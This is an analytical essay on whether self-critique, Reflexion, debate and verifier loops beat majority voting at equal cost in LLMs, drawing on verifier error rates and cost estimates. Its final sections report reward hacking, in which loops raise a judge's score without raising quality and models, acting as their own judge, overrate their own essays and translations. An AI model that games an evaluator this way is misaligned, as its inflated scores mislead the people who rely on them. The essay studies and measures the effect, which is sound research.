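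Parallel sampling loses some of its speed advantage when hardware is scarce, because the samples compete for the same machines. *CoRefine* (2026) reports that a loop averaging 2.7 rounds finished 63% faster than majority voting over 20 samples, mainly because it wrote fewer tokens. In one comparison on competition mathematics, however, the loop cut the time by only 12% and was slightly less accurate.

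### When most candidates are wrong

A loop that selects among answers also pays for its verifier's mistakes. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, t the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It accepts 95 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 16% of the accepted answers are right. The table varies the numbers:

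| Candidates that are right (p) | Right ones accepted (t) | Wrong ones accepted (f) | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |

Accepting fewer wrong answers helps a great deal, while recognising every right one would barely help. Most accepted answers will be right only if t/f is larger than the number of wrong candidates for each right one. Here t/f is 19 and that number is 99, so most accepted answers will be wrong.

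Many real verifiers are worse than the one in the example. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, a language model judging answers to MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. If only 1% of candidates were right, about 2% of the answers it accepted would be right. A rule-based checker with an answer key accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Such checkers mostly fail by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats, while tests of code mostly fail by accepting faulty programs.

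### The limit on resampling

If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, a loop can keep sampling until something passes. A proof checker allows this, and any right answers it rejects only make the search longer. With other verifiers, more attempts also mean more chances to accept a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that these errors limit accuracy no matter how much computation the loop uses.

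Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a loop that samples N answers to a problem and picks one at random from those the verifier accepts:

$$S_N = \frac{p\,t}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

Here, s is the chance that the verifier accepts any one candidate. The expression in brackets is the chance that it accepts at least one of the N candidates. This approaches 100% as N grows, but the fraction in front stays the same. In the earlier example, the chance of returning a right answer is 7% with 10 attempts, 15% with 50 and 16% with 1,000, even though 1,000 attempts almost certainly include a right answer.

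Stroebl and colleagues tested the limit on short programming problems. They used the ordinary tests from HumanEval as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. One problem asked for only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program picked out the positive numbers but turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. For several weaker models, so many of the passing programs were wrong that even unlimited sampling could not match the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o.

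They then counted each right answer as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with free computation. Easy problems pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. With a loss of 4, an accepted answer is worth returning only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. With larger losses, the best number of attempts can be zero. The exact limits depend on the model and the tests, and these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the formula applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

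Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They asked human experts to recheck answers that a verifier had accepted, grouped by how many attempts the problem had needed:

| Attempts needed | Wrong according to experts, % | Wrong according to two judge models, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 12 and 7 |
| 3–4 | 35 | 18 and 10 |
| 5–8 | 49 | 24 and 13 |

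One judge model estimated the verifier's error rate at about half the rate the experts found, and the other estimated it at about a quarter. A builder who had used either judge to audit the verifier would have trusted the verifier too much.

### Harder problems and stronger generators

On harder problems, fewer candidates are right, and verifiers are less likely to recognise those that are. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. As problems got harder, the verifiers accepted a smaller share of right answers, while their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. In a study from Gupta and Joshi's review, a verifier without an answer key rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter. If t fell to 51% in the earlier example, only 9% of accepted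 answers would be right. Each attempt at a hard problem also takes more computation because, as *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found, models write longer answers to the problems they solve least often.

Zhou and colleagues also found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. Iyengar measured this for 17 models on HumanEval, where the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models were more likely to produce passing programs that were wrong. Both findings can hold because a weak model writes many more wrong programs, so more of them can pass in total. If the tests accept every right program, a model that is right 10% of the time and whose wrong programs pass at Vicuna's rate will have 88% of its passing programs right. For a model that is right 90% of the time and whose wrong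 programs pass at GPT-4o's rate, the figure is 97%.

Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of about 11,000 wrong answers to MATH-500 were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judge models. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one made almost no difference on MATH-500, but it raised the share of GPQA science questions solved by 4.8 percentage points when the loop had 64 candidates to choose from. The extra judgments also use more tokens. DeepSeek's proof search, for example, checked each proof 64 times.

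### Expert time

Cheaper tokens don't reduce the time an expert needs to read an answer. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and takes half an hour to check each answer. With the verifier whose accepted answers are right 16% of the time, the loop generates about 105 candidates for each right answer the verifier accepts. Those candidates cost $2.27 at 2.2 cents each, not counting the verifier. The expert has to read about six accepted answers to find a right one, which costs $310. Cutting token prices by 90% would reduce the total by less than 1%. Halving the verifier's false acceptances would reduce the cost of the expert to about $180.

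According to *FUSE* (2026), builders use imperfect verifiers because expert labels are slow and expensive to get. But measuring how imperfect a verifier is also takes labels. Experts can estimate how many accepted answers are right by checking a sample. Estimating how many right answers the verifier rejects is much harder. In the example with 10,000 candidates, only five of the 9,410 rejected answers are right, so an expert would read nearly 1,900 rejections on average for each right answer found. Cheaper sources of right answers, such as problems with known solutions, may not represent the problems that matter.

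The labels can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments on the steps in math solutions.

### Slow tests and repeated evaluation

Some answers can be judged only by trying them in the world. If a laboratory test takes a week, three rounds of revision take at least three weeks, however fast the model is. A laboratory with enough room could test seven independent designs in one week. Software tests are cheaper but can also hold up each revision. An hour in one of OpenAI's 4-gigabyte containers costs 36 cents, but three rounds with an hour-long test still take three hours. The wait also outlasts the standard five-minute cache, so the next call may be billed at full price for the history.

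A builder can run a quick substitute test on every draft and save the slow test for drafts that pass. This saves time, but the quick test is another imperfect verifier and wrongly accepts some drafts. Agents that do machine-learning research face the same choice when a full training run takes too long.

Loops that train a model also need to re-evaluate both the model and the verifier after each round. Iyengar compared answers from a stronger and a weaker Llama model on MATH-500. With 16 of 19 reward models, the stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed score threshold more often than the weaker model's. Adjusting the threshold for each Llama model removed the difference, but that requires new labelled answers. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust, so its builder would have to write better tests.

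Running the evaluation costs money too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that testing Claude Fable 5 on one collection of benchmarks cost $9,940, twice as much as testing Opus 4.8. Repeating that after each of ten training rounds would cost nearly $100,000. Most builders can use smaller tests, but these are less able to detect small gains. Yang and colleagues add that fixed benchmarks soon become outdated, so builders also have to pay for writing new ones.

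### Falling prices and cheap checks

Token prices keep falling, and Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1, but a lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 had the same prices as Fable 5 for ordinary input and output, but cost $3.76 per test task instead of $3.14 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. The increase would have been about $1.40 larger without cheaper cache reads.

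Falling prices also help the alternatives to a loop. If input and output tokens both become 20% cheaper, so do seven independent answers, and their cost relative to the loop stays the same. Cheaper cache reads, however, favour long loops, which reread the most text. Falling prices help most when tokens make up nearly all of the loop's cost and a reliable program can check the result.

The other reply is that checking can cost less than generating. The saving depends on how much the verifier writes. In the example, a new answer costs 2.2 cents, while a 300-token critique costs 1.8 cents, including the tokens the critic reads. A ten-token verdict would cost 0.6 cents. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that verifiers that output only a score are more practical under realistic budgets than ones that write out their reasoning.

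A verifier's low price doesn't indicate how often it accepts wrong answers. For some problems, checking takes little computation and is reliable. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply proposed factors to check them. Proof checkers are similarly reliable once somebody has stated the theorem correctly. A good verifier can also make up for a weaker generator. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemma2-9B nearly matched the larger Gemma2-27B when GPT-4o filtered their answers. But with strong generators, and on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o helped little more than a much smaller verifier. In those cases, a builder could save money by using the smaller verifier, but neither would improve the answers much.

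## Comparing a loop with more samples at equal cost

A loop may beat a single answer only because it uses more computation. If the loop scores five points higher than a single answer, and a majority vote using the same amount of computation scores eight points higher, the builder should use the majority vote instead.

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested this objection more generally by giving majority voting and several published methods the same limit of about 20 calls per question, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 100 questions from each of five test sets, majority voting matched or beat both Reflexion and debate between models. Olausson and colleagues had made a similar comparison for code repair in 2023.

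Two methods, Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts, beat voting in some settings. Reflexion won by a wide margin when its evaluator had access to the right answers, but lost that advantage when GPT-4 was the evaluator. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recognised 99% of its right answers as right but only 16% of its wrong answers as wrong. Tree of Thoughts proposes partial solutions, judges them and drops the weak ones. With GPT-4 it was far ahead on the Game of 24, where voting levelled off early, but with GPT-3.5 it fell well behind voting.

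The accuracy of voting levels off because more samples help on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority of 5 samples is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 15 is right 79% of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 21%. A very large vote therefore solves only the questions where the model's most common answer is right. To beat a very large vote, a loop has to solve some of the questions where that answer is wrong.

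### Building the voting curve

A vote can use any number of samples, so its accuracy forms a curve that rises with cost. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Iliya Mirzaei of Stony Brook University compares each method with the point on that curve where voting costs the same:

1. Run the loop on a fixed set of questions and count every token it writes, including critiques, reflections and verdicts.
2. Sample 16 independent answers to each of the same questions.
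3. Draw N answers at random from each pool of 16 and take the majority. Repeat this 200 times for each of several values of N, and average the accuracy and the cost.
4. Find the accuracy of voting at the loop's own average cost, drawing a straight line between neighbouring values of N.
5. Compare the two methods question by question, and resample the questions to estimate the margin of error.

The builder can use the same pool of samples to test every loop. The straight line lies slightly below the true curve, which favours the loop. Not counting the tokens that the model reads also favours the loop.

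Two errors in Mirzaei's own experiment could have distorted its results. One method required the model to read eight of its solutions together, and long solutions exceeded the server's length limit. This caused 151 requests to fail, mostly on hard questions. In one setting, a single answer was right on 67.9% of the remaining questions, compared with 47.3% of the full set, so leaving out the failed requests would have made the method look much better than it was. Mirzaei reran the missing questions. The analysis program also mistakenly scored this method as a vote, which hid its losses until a separate calculation revealed the error.

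With 150 questions, the test can usually detect differences of five or six points. Narrowing the margin of error to two points would take about 1,000 questions.

### Ten losses and no wins

Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. He compared seven methods with voting on the two smaller models and four on the largest, which makes 36 comparisons across the two datasets. About two of the 36 would look significant at the 5% level by chance even if no method differed from voting, so Mirzaei corrected for the number of methods tested in each setting. No method was reliably better than voting at equal cost. Ten results were reliably worse, and the other 26 showed no reliable difference. Only two of those ten remain significant under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons.

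In all ten results, the model inspected or rewrote its own work. Three were for Self-Refine, four for a version of Reflexion that always retried, and three for a method in which the model picked the best of its own eight answers.

On GSM8K, a single answer from the smallest model was right 72.0% of the time and took 292 tokens. Self-Refine was also right 72.0% of the time but took 1,784 tokens. The model's sampled answers averaged 297 tokens, so six of them would take about as many tokens as Self-Refine. Voting over six answers scored 78.3%. The 95% interval for the 6.3-point difference runs from 1.2 to 11.5 points, but this result is not one of the ten because it was not significant after the correction.

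| Model and test | Single answer, % | Self-Refine, % | Voting at Self-Refine's cost, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer, either because its revisions changed almost nothing or because they broke as many answers as they fixed. Revision lowered accuracy in only one setting, so Self-Refine lost to voting mainly because voting used the extra tokens to raise accuracy. The version of Reflexion that always retried never scored higher than a single answer.

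### Choosing an answer or counting answers

The methods in these comparisons arguably differ in too many ways, so Mirzaei held the samples fixed. The model wrote eight answers to each question and then selected one as most likely to be correct. Mirzaei compared that choice with the most common answer among the same eight.

| Model | GSM8K, model's choice, % | GSM8K, most common, % | MATH-500, model's choice, % | MATH-500, most common, % |
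|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.3 | 79.3 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B | 84.0 | 89.3 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Counting scored 5 to 17 points higher with the two smaller models. The smallest model picked the first answer in the list about three quarters of the time, so its choice was only slightly better than a random one. At 7B, the gaps were one or two points and could be due to chance.

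The gap faded mainly because the larger 7B model usually chose the same answer as counting would have given. Its choice differed on 8 of the 150 GSM8K questions, compared with 30 for the smallest model. When the two differed and one of them was right, the 7B model was right a fifth of the time on GSM8K and a third of the time on MATH-500, though these figures come from very few questions. A model has to be right in more than half of these cases to beat counting, and a builder can measure this rate directly.

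A limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some of the longer MATH-500 solutions. This hurts a single answer more than a vote, which needs only some of its samples to finish. On the 109 questions that every method finished, the 7B model's choice beat voting at equal cost by 2.7 points, whereas it lost by 2.4 points on the full set. Those 109 questions were shorter and easier, so this is only a hint that judging can catch up with voting.

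### A loop that never retried

Reflexion retries only when its evaluator rejects an answer, and in this experiment the model evaluated its own answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged all 300 of them correct, although about a quarter of those on GSM8K and more than half of those on MATH-500 were wrong. The loop therefore never retried and produced only one answer and a verdict per problem. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K with 323 tokens, the same accuracy as a debate that used 2,539. Someone who saw only the accuracy and token counts would have wrongly concluded that Reflexion's loop was very efficient.

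The 3-billion-parameter model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. When Mirzaei forced the smallest model to reflect and retry three times, it scored 71.3% on GSM8K. Researchers should record how often any self-triggered loop runs.

The results cover small models from one family, short mathematics problems and one author's prompts, with no tuning. A differently worded request might have led the smallest model to flag its own answers as doubtful more often. These methods may also be poorly suited to mathematics, because a critique has little to improve when the answer is one number. Self-Refine's largest published gains came from tasks such as dialogue, where a reply can be better or worse in many ways.

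### Debate between models

In a debate, several models, or several copies of one model, first answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a fixed number of rounds, they vote. Voting right after the first round would be ordinary majority voting, so a fair comparison measures whether another round gains more than the same number of extra samples.

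Wang and colleagues found that a loop did not beat drawing more samples at equal cost. They ran six copies of GPT-3.5 for three rounds. After the first round, accuracy rose more slowly than with voting, and the answers became less varied with each round. Unlike independent samples, models that read one another's answers can influence each other and settle on the same wrong one.

In Mirzaei's experiment, debate scored two to six points below voting at equal cost in all four settings, but none of the differences was reliable. Mirzaei also cites a theoretical result by Choi and colleagues (2025). In their model of debate, a round of discussion leaves an agent's average belief in the right answer unchanged, so only the vote is expected to raise accuracy.

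### Reading takes up room for reasoning

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied debates in which each agent has a fixed window of tokens for everything it reads and writes. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, each message from another agent takes m, and fixed instructions take c, then an agent in a group of n has this much room to reason:

$$g = W - q - (n-1)\,m - c$$

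In their experiments an average GSM8K question took 128 tokens, a message 320 and the instructions 64. The formula gives these amounts of room, in tokens:

| Agents | Window of 1,200 | Window of 2,500 | Window of 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,008 | 2,308 | 6,308 |
| 2 | 688 | 1,988 | 5,988 |
| 4 | 48 | 1,348 | 5,348 |
| 8 | None | 68 | 4,068 |

With voting, every sample has the room in the first row, because it reads only the question. (In practice, the researchers gave each agent at least 64 tokens and at most 2,048.)

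To find out how much room a model needs, they limited the length of single answers and fitted a curve to the accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the curve is

$$\text{accuracy} = 87.4\% \times \frac{g^{6.9}}{g^{6.9} + 256^{6.9}}$$

The model reaches half its maximum accuracy with 256 tokens, about the length of its typical solution. In the 1,200-token window, the curve predicts that each agent will be right 87% of the time in a group of two, 81% in a group of three and almost never in a group of four. More votes cannot help if no agent has room to finish its solution.

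Debate can still win if reading other answers makes the agents accurate enough to repay the lost room. Let φ(g) be the share of its maximum accuracy that an agent reaches with g tokens, p<sub>max</sub> that maximum, and Δp<sub>max</sub> the amount by which reading raises it. Debate can beat voting only when

$$\Delta p_{\max}\,\phi(g_{\text{debate}}) > p_{\max}\,\big(\phi(g_{\text{vote}}) - \phi(g_{\text{debate}})\big)$$

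For three agents in the smallest window, reading other answers would have to raise the maximum by about 7 points. Nguyen and colleagues found that reading one other answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 2.0 points and raised Falcon3-7B's by 2.3. On a second test, the changes were −3.8 and +4.1 points.

One study compared debate with voting across five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, four question sets, seven windows and seven group sizes from two to eight, for a total of 980 settings. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them. On a stricter statistical test, voting was significantly better in 57% of settings and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest.

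The 93% depends partly on the choice of windows, which ranged from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens. At the smallest window, voting led by 42 points, or by 14 if we exclude settings that gave agents only the minimum room. In an extra test of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the lead fell below one point at 6,000 tokens, and there was no clear difference up to 32,000. Current commercial models have much larger windows, so reading usually costs money but doesn't leave them short of room. Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result, with debate ahead, when each agent has its own separate context. However, Nguyen and colleagues matched the window and the number of agents, not the total number of tokens. Each debating agent wrote two answers and each voting sample only one, so a comparison at equal total tokens would favour voting more.

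The same explanation applies to self-refinement. A model that rereads its own draft has W − q − m − c tokens left, the same as an agent in a two-agent debate, but there is no vote to make up for the lost tokens. At the smallest window, two revisions lowered accuracy for every model on every test, by 1.3 to 44.3 points. With larger windows, revision sometimes helped. The best gain for each model and test ranged from 0 to 6.7 points, with a median of about one, even though the researchers picked the best window and number of rounds after seeing the results. The weakest model gained nothing at any window, and the strongest models had little room to improve on the easier questions.

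### When continuing beats starting again

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion with larger models. They had five open models, including Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2, answer each question several times, either independently or by building on their previous attempts. Both methods ended with a vote over all the attempts. Building on earlier attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. When Qwen3-235B made six attempts at each problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it scored 76.7% by building on earlier attempts and 30.0% with independent ones.

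A limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt may explain much of this, because long competition solutions may not fit. An independent attempt that reaches the limit before finishing produces no answer, but the next attempt in a sequence can continue from the unfinished one. Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-235B, reported that the model scored about 70% on the same competition, so a score of 30% suggests that many answers were cut off. The limit could also explain why the median lead was about 17 points on the two AIME competitions but only 2.5 on GPQA, whose science questions probably need shorter solutions.

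Sharma and Chopra also matched the maximum number of tokens rather than the number each method wrote. AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Some of their figures for the sequential runs also differ by 10 points between two tables. The smaller lead on GPQA is better evidence for building on earlier attempts, but a repeat with a higher limit and a count of the tokens used would be more convincing.

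In the debate study, a tight context window put debaters at a disadvantage because they had too little room to reason. In this experiment, a tight limit on each attempt hurt independent sampling instead, by cutting off answers before they were finished. A builder should check how many answers each method failed to complete before drawing any conclusion about the value of criticism.

### Verifiers trained to judge

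The models in Mirzaei's experiment had no special training as judges. Mirzaei cites work by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) in which a model of about 7 billion parameters that was trained to verify its own answers did beat majority voting.

A separate trained verifier can help too. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with 7-billion-parameter verifiers. The method gives each reasoning step two scores as the generator writes it. One estimates whether the step is correct, and the other whether the solution is likely to succeed from there. The higher the scores, the more likely the method is to keep the step. If it rejects the step, it samples another, up to five times. It builds five solutions this way and takes a vote.

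The accuracies below are averages over five sets of questions. The tokens and the estimated computation are per question on one of the five, the competition problems of MATH. Computation is in trillions of operations and includes the verifiers:

| Method | Average accuracy, % | Tokens written, MATH | Computation, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 47.9 | 587 | 2 |
| Vote of 5 | 53.0 | 2,928 | 9 |
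| Vote of 25 | 56.2 | 14,778 | 45 |
| Vote of 5, weighted by the verifier | 54.5 | 2,964 | 52 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by the verifier | 59.4 | 14,791 | 253 |
| Guided solutions | 63.1 | 15,179 | 290 |

Both verifier methods beat plain voting when each method writes about 15,000 tokens. But that count omits most of the computation, which goes to having the much larger verifiers read the generator's work. On MATH, a plain vote over 25 answers and a weighted vote over five both take about 50 trillion operations. If the two also take similar computation on the other tests, the plain vote scores higher on average, at 56.2% against 54.5%. On MATH, which resembles the verifiers' training problems, the weighted vote scores higher, at 78.0% against 76.5%.

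Guided solutions would probably keep their lead over plain voting even if voting used more samples. Going from 5 samples to 25 raised plain voting by 3.2 points. Increasing to 125 samples would take roughly 225 trillion operations per MATH problem, and if it brought the same gain, the average would reach only 59.4%. However, Fadeeva and colleagues did not test a vote that large, or a generator as large as the verifiers.

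How a loop uses its verifier also matters. A search that always kept the steps with the highest correctness scores averaged 46.0%, lower than the average for a single answer, even though on MATH it generated more tokens than any other method in the table. Some steps score well only because they restate the problem, and always keeping the top-scoring steps also magnifies the verifier's mistakes.

### Debate about harmful requests

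Debate has done better on safety than on mathematics. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) gave small models requests designed to provoke harmful replies. Three models replied, read one another's replies and revised their own, for three rounds. In the best version, GPT-4o-mini also questioned their reasoning. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. Another model turned the unsafe replies into short lessons, which the debaters could consult for similar requests.

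The researchers compared debate with self-critique, in which each model revised its own reply using written principles, as in Constitutional AI. Self-critique used about 35% fewer tokens per turn, so they gave it extra rounds until the token totals were nearly equal. Three rounds of debate still produced fewer unsafe replies. Qwen3-8B needed up to nine rounds of self-critique to come close.

The stored lessons account for much of this advantage. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies for one group of three models, with equal numbers of rounds rather than tokens. The harmful requests are direct in HarmBench and hidden in conversations in CoSafe.

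| Method | HarmBench, % | CoSafe, % |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 44.4 | 8.1 |
| Self-critique with written principles | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| Debate with a questioner | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Debate with a questioner and stored lessons | 6.4 | 3.4 |

On HarmBench, debate without the lessons was much less safe than self-critique. LlamaGuard also supplied the labels behind the lessons and the final scores, so the debaters may partly have learned what LlamaGuard flags. Asad and colleagues found that LlamaGuard's judgments matched human ones well on a sample of the replies. That makes the overlap less worrying, but the comparison is still unequal because self-critique had no feedback from LlamaGuard.

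Debate was also compared with independent samples on HarmBench requests. When each model wrote five replies per request, 42.7% of the replies were unsafe on average. A selector that always picked a safe reply when at least one of the five was safe would reduce this to 29.7%. Debate without stored lessons did about as well, at 28.9%. In this case, reading other models' replies helped in a way that extra samples alone did not. One possible reason is that a model can recognise a harmful reply more easily than a mistake in a proof, so a warning from another model is more likely to be right. However, some models gave a safe reply at first and an unsafe one after further discussion.

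### Tasks without a majority, and stronger models

Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare. Two good essays or product designs will never be identical, so there are no matching answers to count. The alternatives are to pick a draft at random or to have a judge choose among several, and self-critique may well beat either. A fair test would give the judge as many drafts as the loop's budget allows, then have people compare the judge's choice with the loop's final text without knowing which is which.

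If a program can check a draft, the loop should be compared with independent drafts checked by the same program. In the exact-feedback experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's revisions easily beat independent drafts because the program reported exactly how many words to add or remove, and only the revisions could use that information.

Few published tests compare self-critique or debate with voting at equal cost on frontier models. In the voting experiments described here, the strongest general-purpose models are open models from 2025, and the GPT-4 that Wang and colleagues used dates from 2023. Asad and colleagues tested debate with Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the full-size DeepSeek-R1, and the replies became safer from round to round, but they did not compare methods at equal cost. The results from small models may not carry over to frontier models, because a model that judges answers better could more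 often be right when it overrules a majority. Newer models also check more within each answer, which leaves less for either method to add.

Builders can run this comparison on their own tasks. Sampling 16 answers to each of 150 questions takes 2,400 calls. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, with 200-token questions and 500-token answers, that costs about $52, or about $244 if each answer also uses 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning.

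## Detecting a loop that raises its score and not its quality

To compare a loop with a simpler method, the builder needs a way to measure quality. Mathematics has answer keys, but for an essay or medical advice the builder may have only a judge's score. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring answers selects both good answers and answers that the judge overrates. The scores therefore rise faster than the quality of the answers, even if the judge has no bias.

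### Half the gain can be luck

Let Q be an answer's true quality and S its score, both measured from their averages, and let ε be an independent error:

$$S = Q + \varepsilon$$

If Q and ε follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\; s$$

where σ² is the variance of each. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so only half of the top scorer's lead is real. If both variances are 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so picking the top scorer from 16 candidates raises the score by about 2.5 and the quality by about 1.25.

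| Candidates | Rise in score, error variance 1 | Rise in quality | Rise in score, error variance 3 | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.25 |

With the noisier judge, the measured gain is larger but the true gain is smaller. A second judge with independent errors would score the winner at its true quality on average, because the loop did not select for errors in that judge's scores.

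Small test sets produce the same effect. Suppose 16 versions of a prompt each have a 50% chance of passing any test question. If their results are independent, the best version will pass about 72% of 16 questions by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this inflation in two programs that rewrite prompts automatically. With 16 test questions, it reached 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2.

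### Rare errors that selection finds

In the simple model, more candidates always raise quality, though by less than the score suggests. Quality can fall if the judge greatly overrates a few unusual answers. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | How often the model writes it, % | True quality | Judge's score |
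|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

On 96% of answers this judge is wrong by at most 0.1, and its average score almost equals the average quality. A builder who tested it on ordinary answers would find little wrong with it. But a loop that keeps the top-scoring answer gets these results, calculated from the numbers above:

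| Candidates | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

With eight candidates, the loop most often returns C, the best kind, but with 256 it returns E 72% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K as the number of candidates grew.

According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality may also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The judge's score can rise in all of these cases, so a builder can't tell from the score which one is happening.

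### Essays that please their own judge

Revision can also exploit a judge's errors, since each round moves the text towards whatever the judge rewards. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays, with each model acting as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge gave advice and scored the essay from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote it. People with a background in the humanities then scored the essays using the same criteria. Three people read each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

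With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both kept rising. A separate copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore judge these essays reasonably well, but it scored them too high inside the loop.

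The gap appeared when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it widened when that number rose from one to three. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although 23 essays per setting could easily be too few to detect a modest one. The problem was milder with GPT-4, and human ratings of its later essays improved. Both models are old, but the results suggest a simple precaution, which is to show the judge the current draft without the conversation that produced it.

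### Do models favour their own writing?

Scores can also inflate without a shared conversation. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences and revise the translations for ten rounds, showing the models only the latest version and its feedback. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. For translations from Yoruba, the gap between the model's scores and a human rater's grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale for GPT-4, and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini. The human rater's scores did not measurably improve.

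GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes as one about four rats that had developed it. Two revisions changed the wording but kept the mistake. GPT-4 raised its score for its own translation from −11 to 0, a perfect score, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions. Across the translations, an automatic measure did find that the texts became more fluent.

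Xu and colleagues interpret the growing gap as self-bias, but part of it could come from selection. A loop that keeps only higher-scoring revisions would show a growing gap even if its judge's errors were random. Selection could also explain part of their finding that Llama-2 7B overrated its answers by 8.8 points with a single sample and by 20.9 points when it picked the best of 32.

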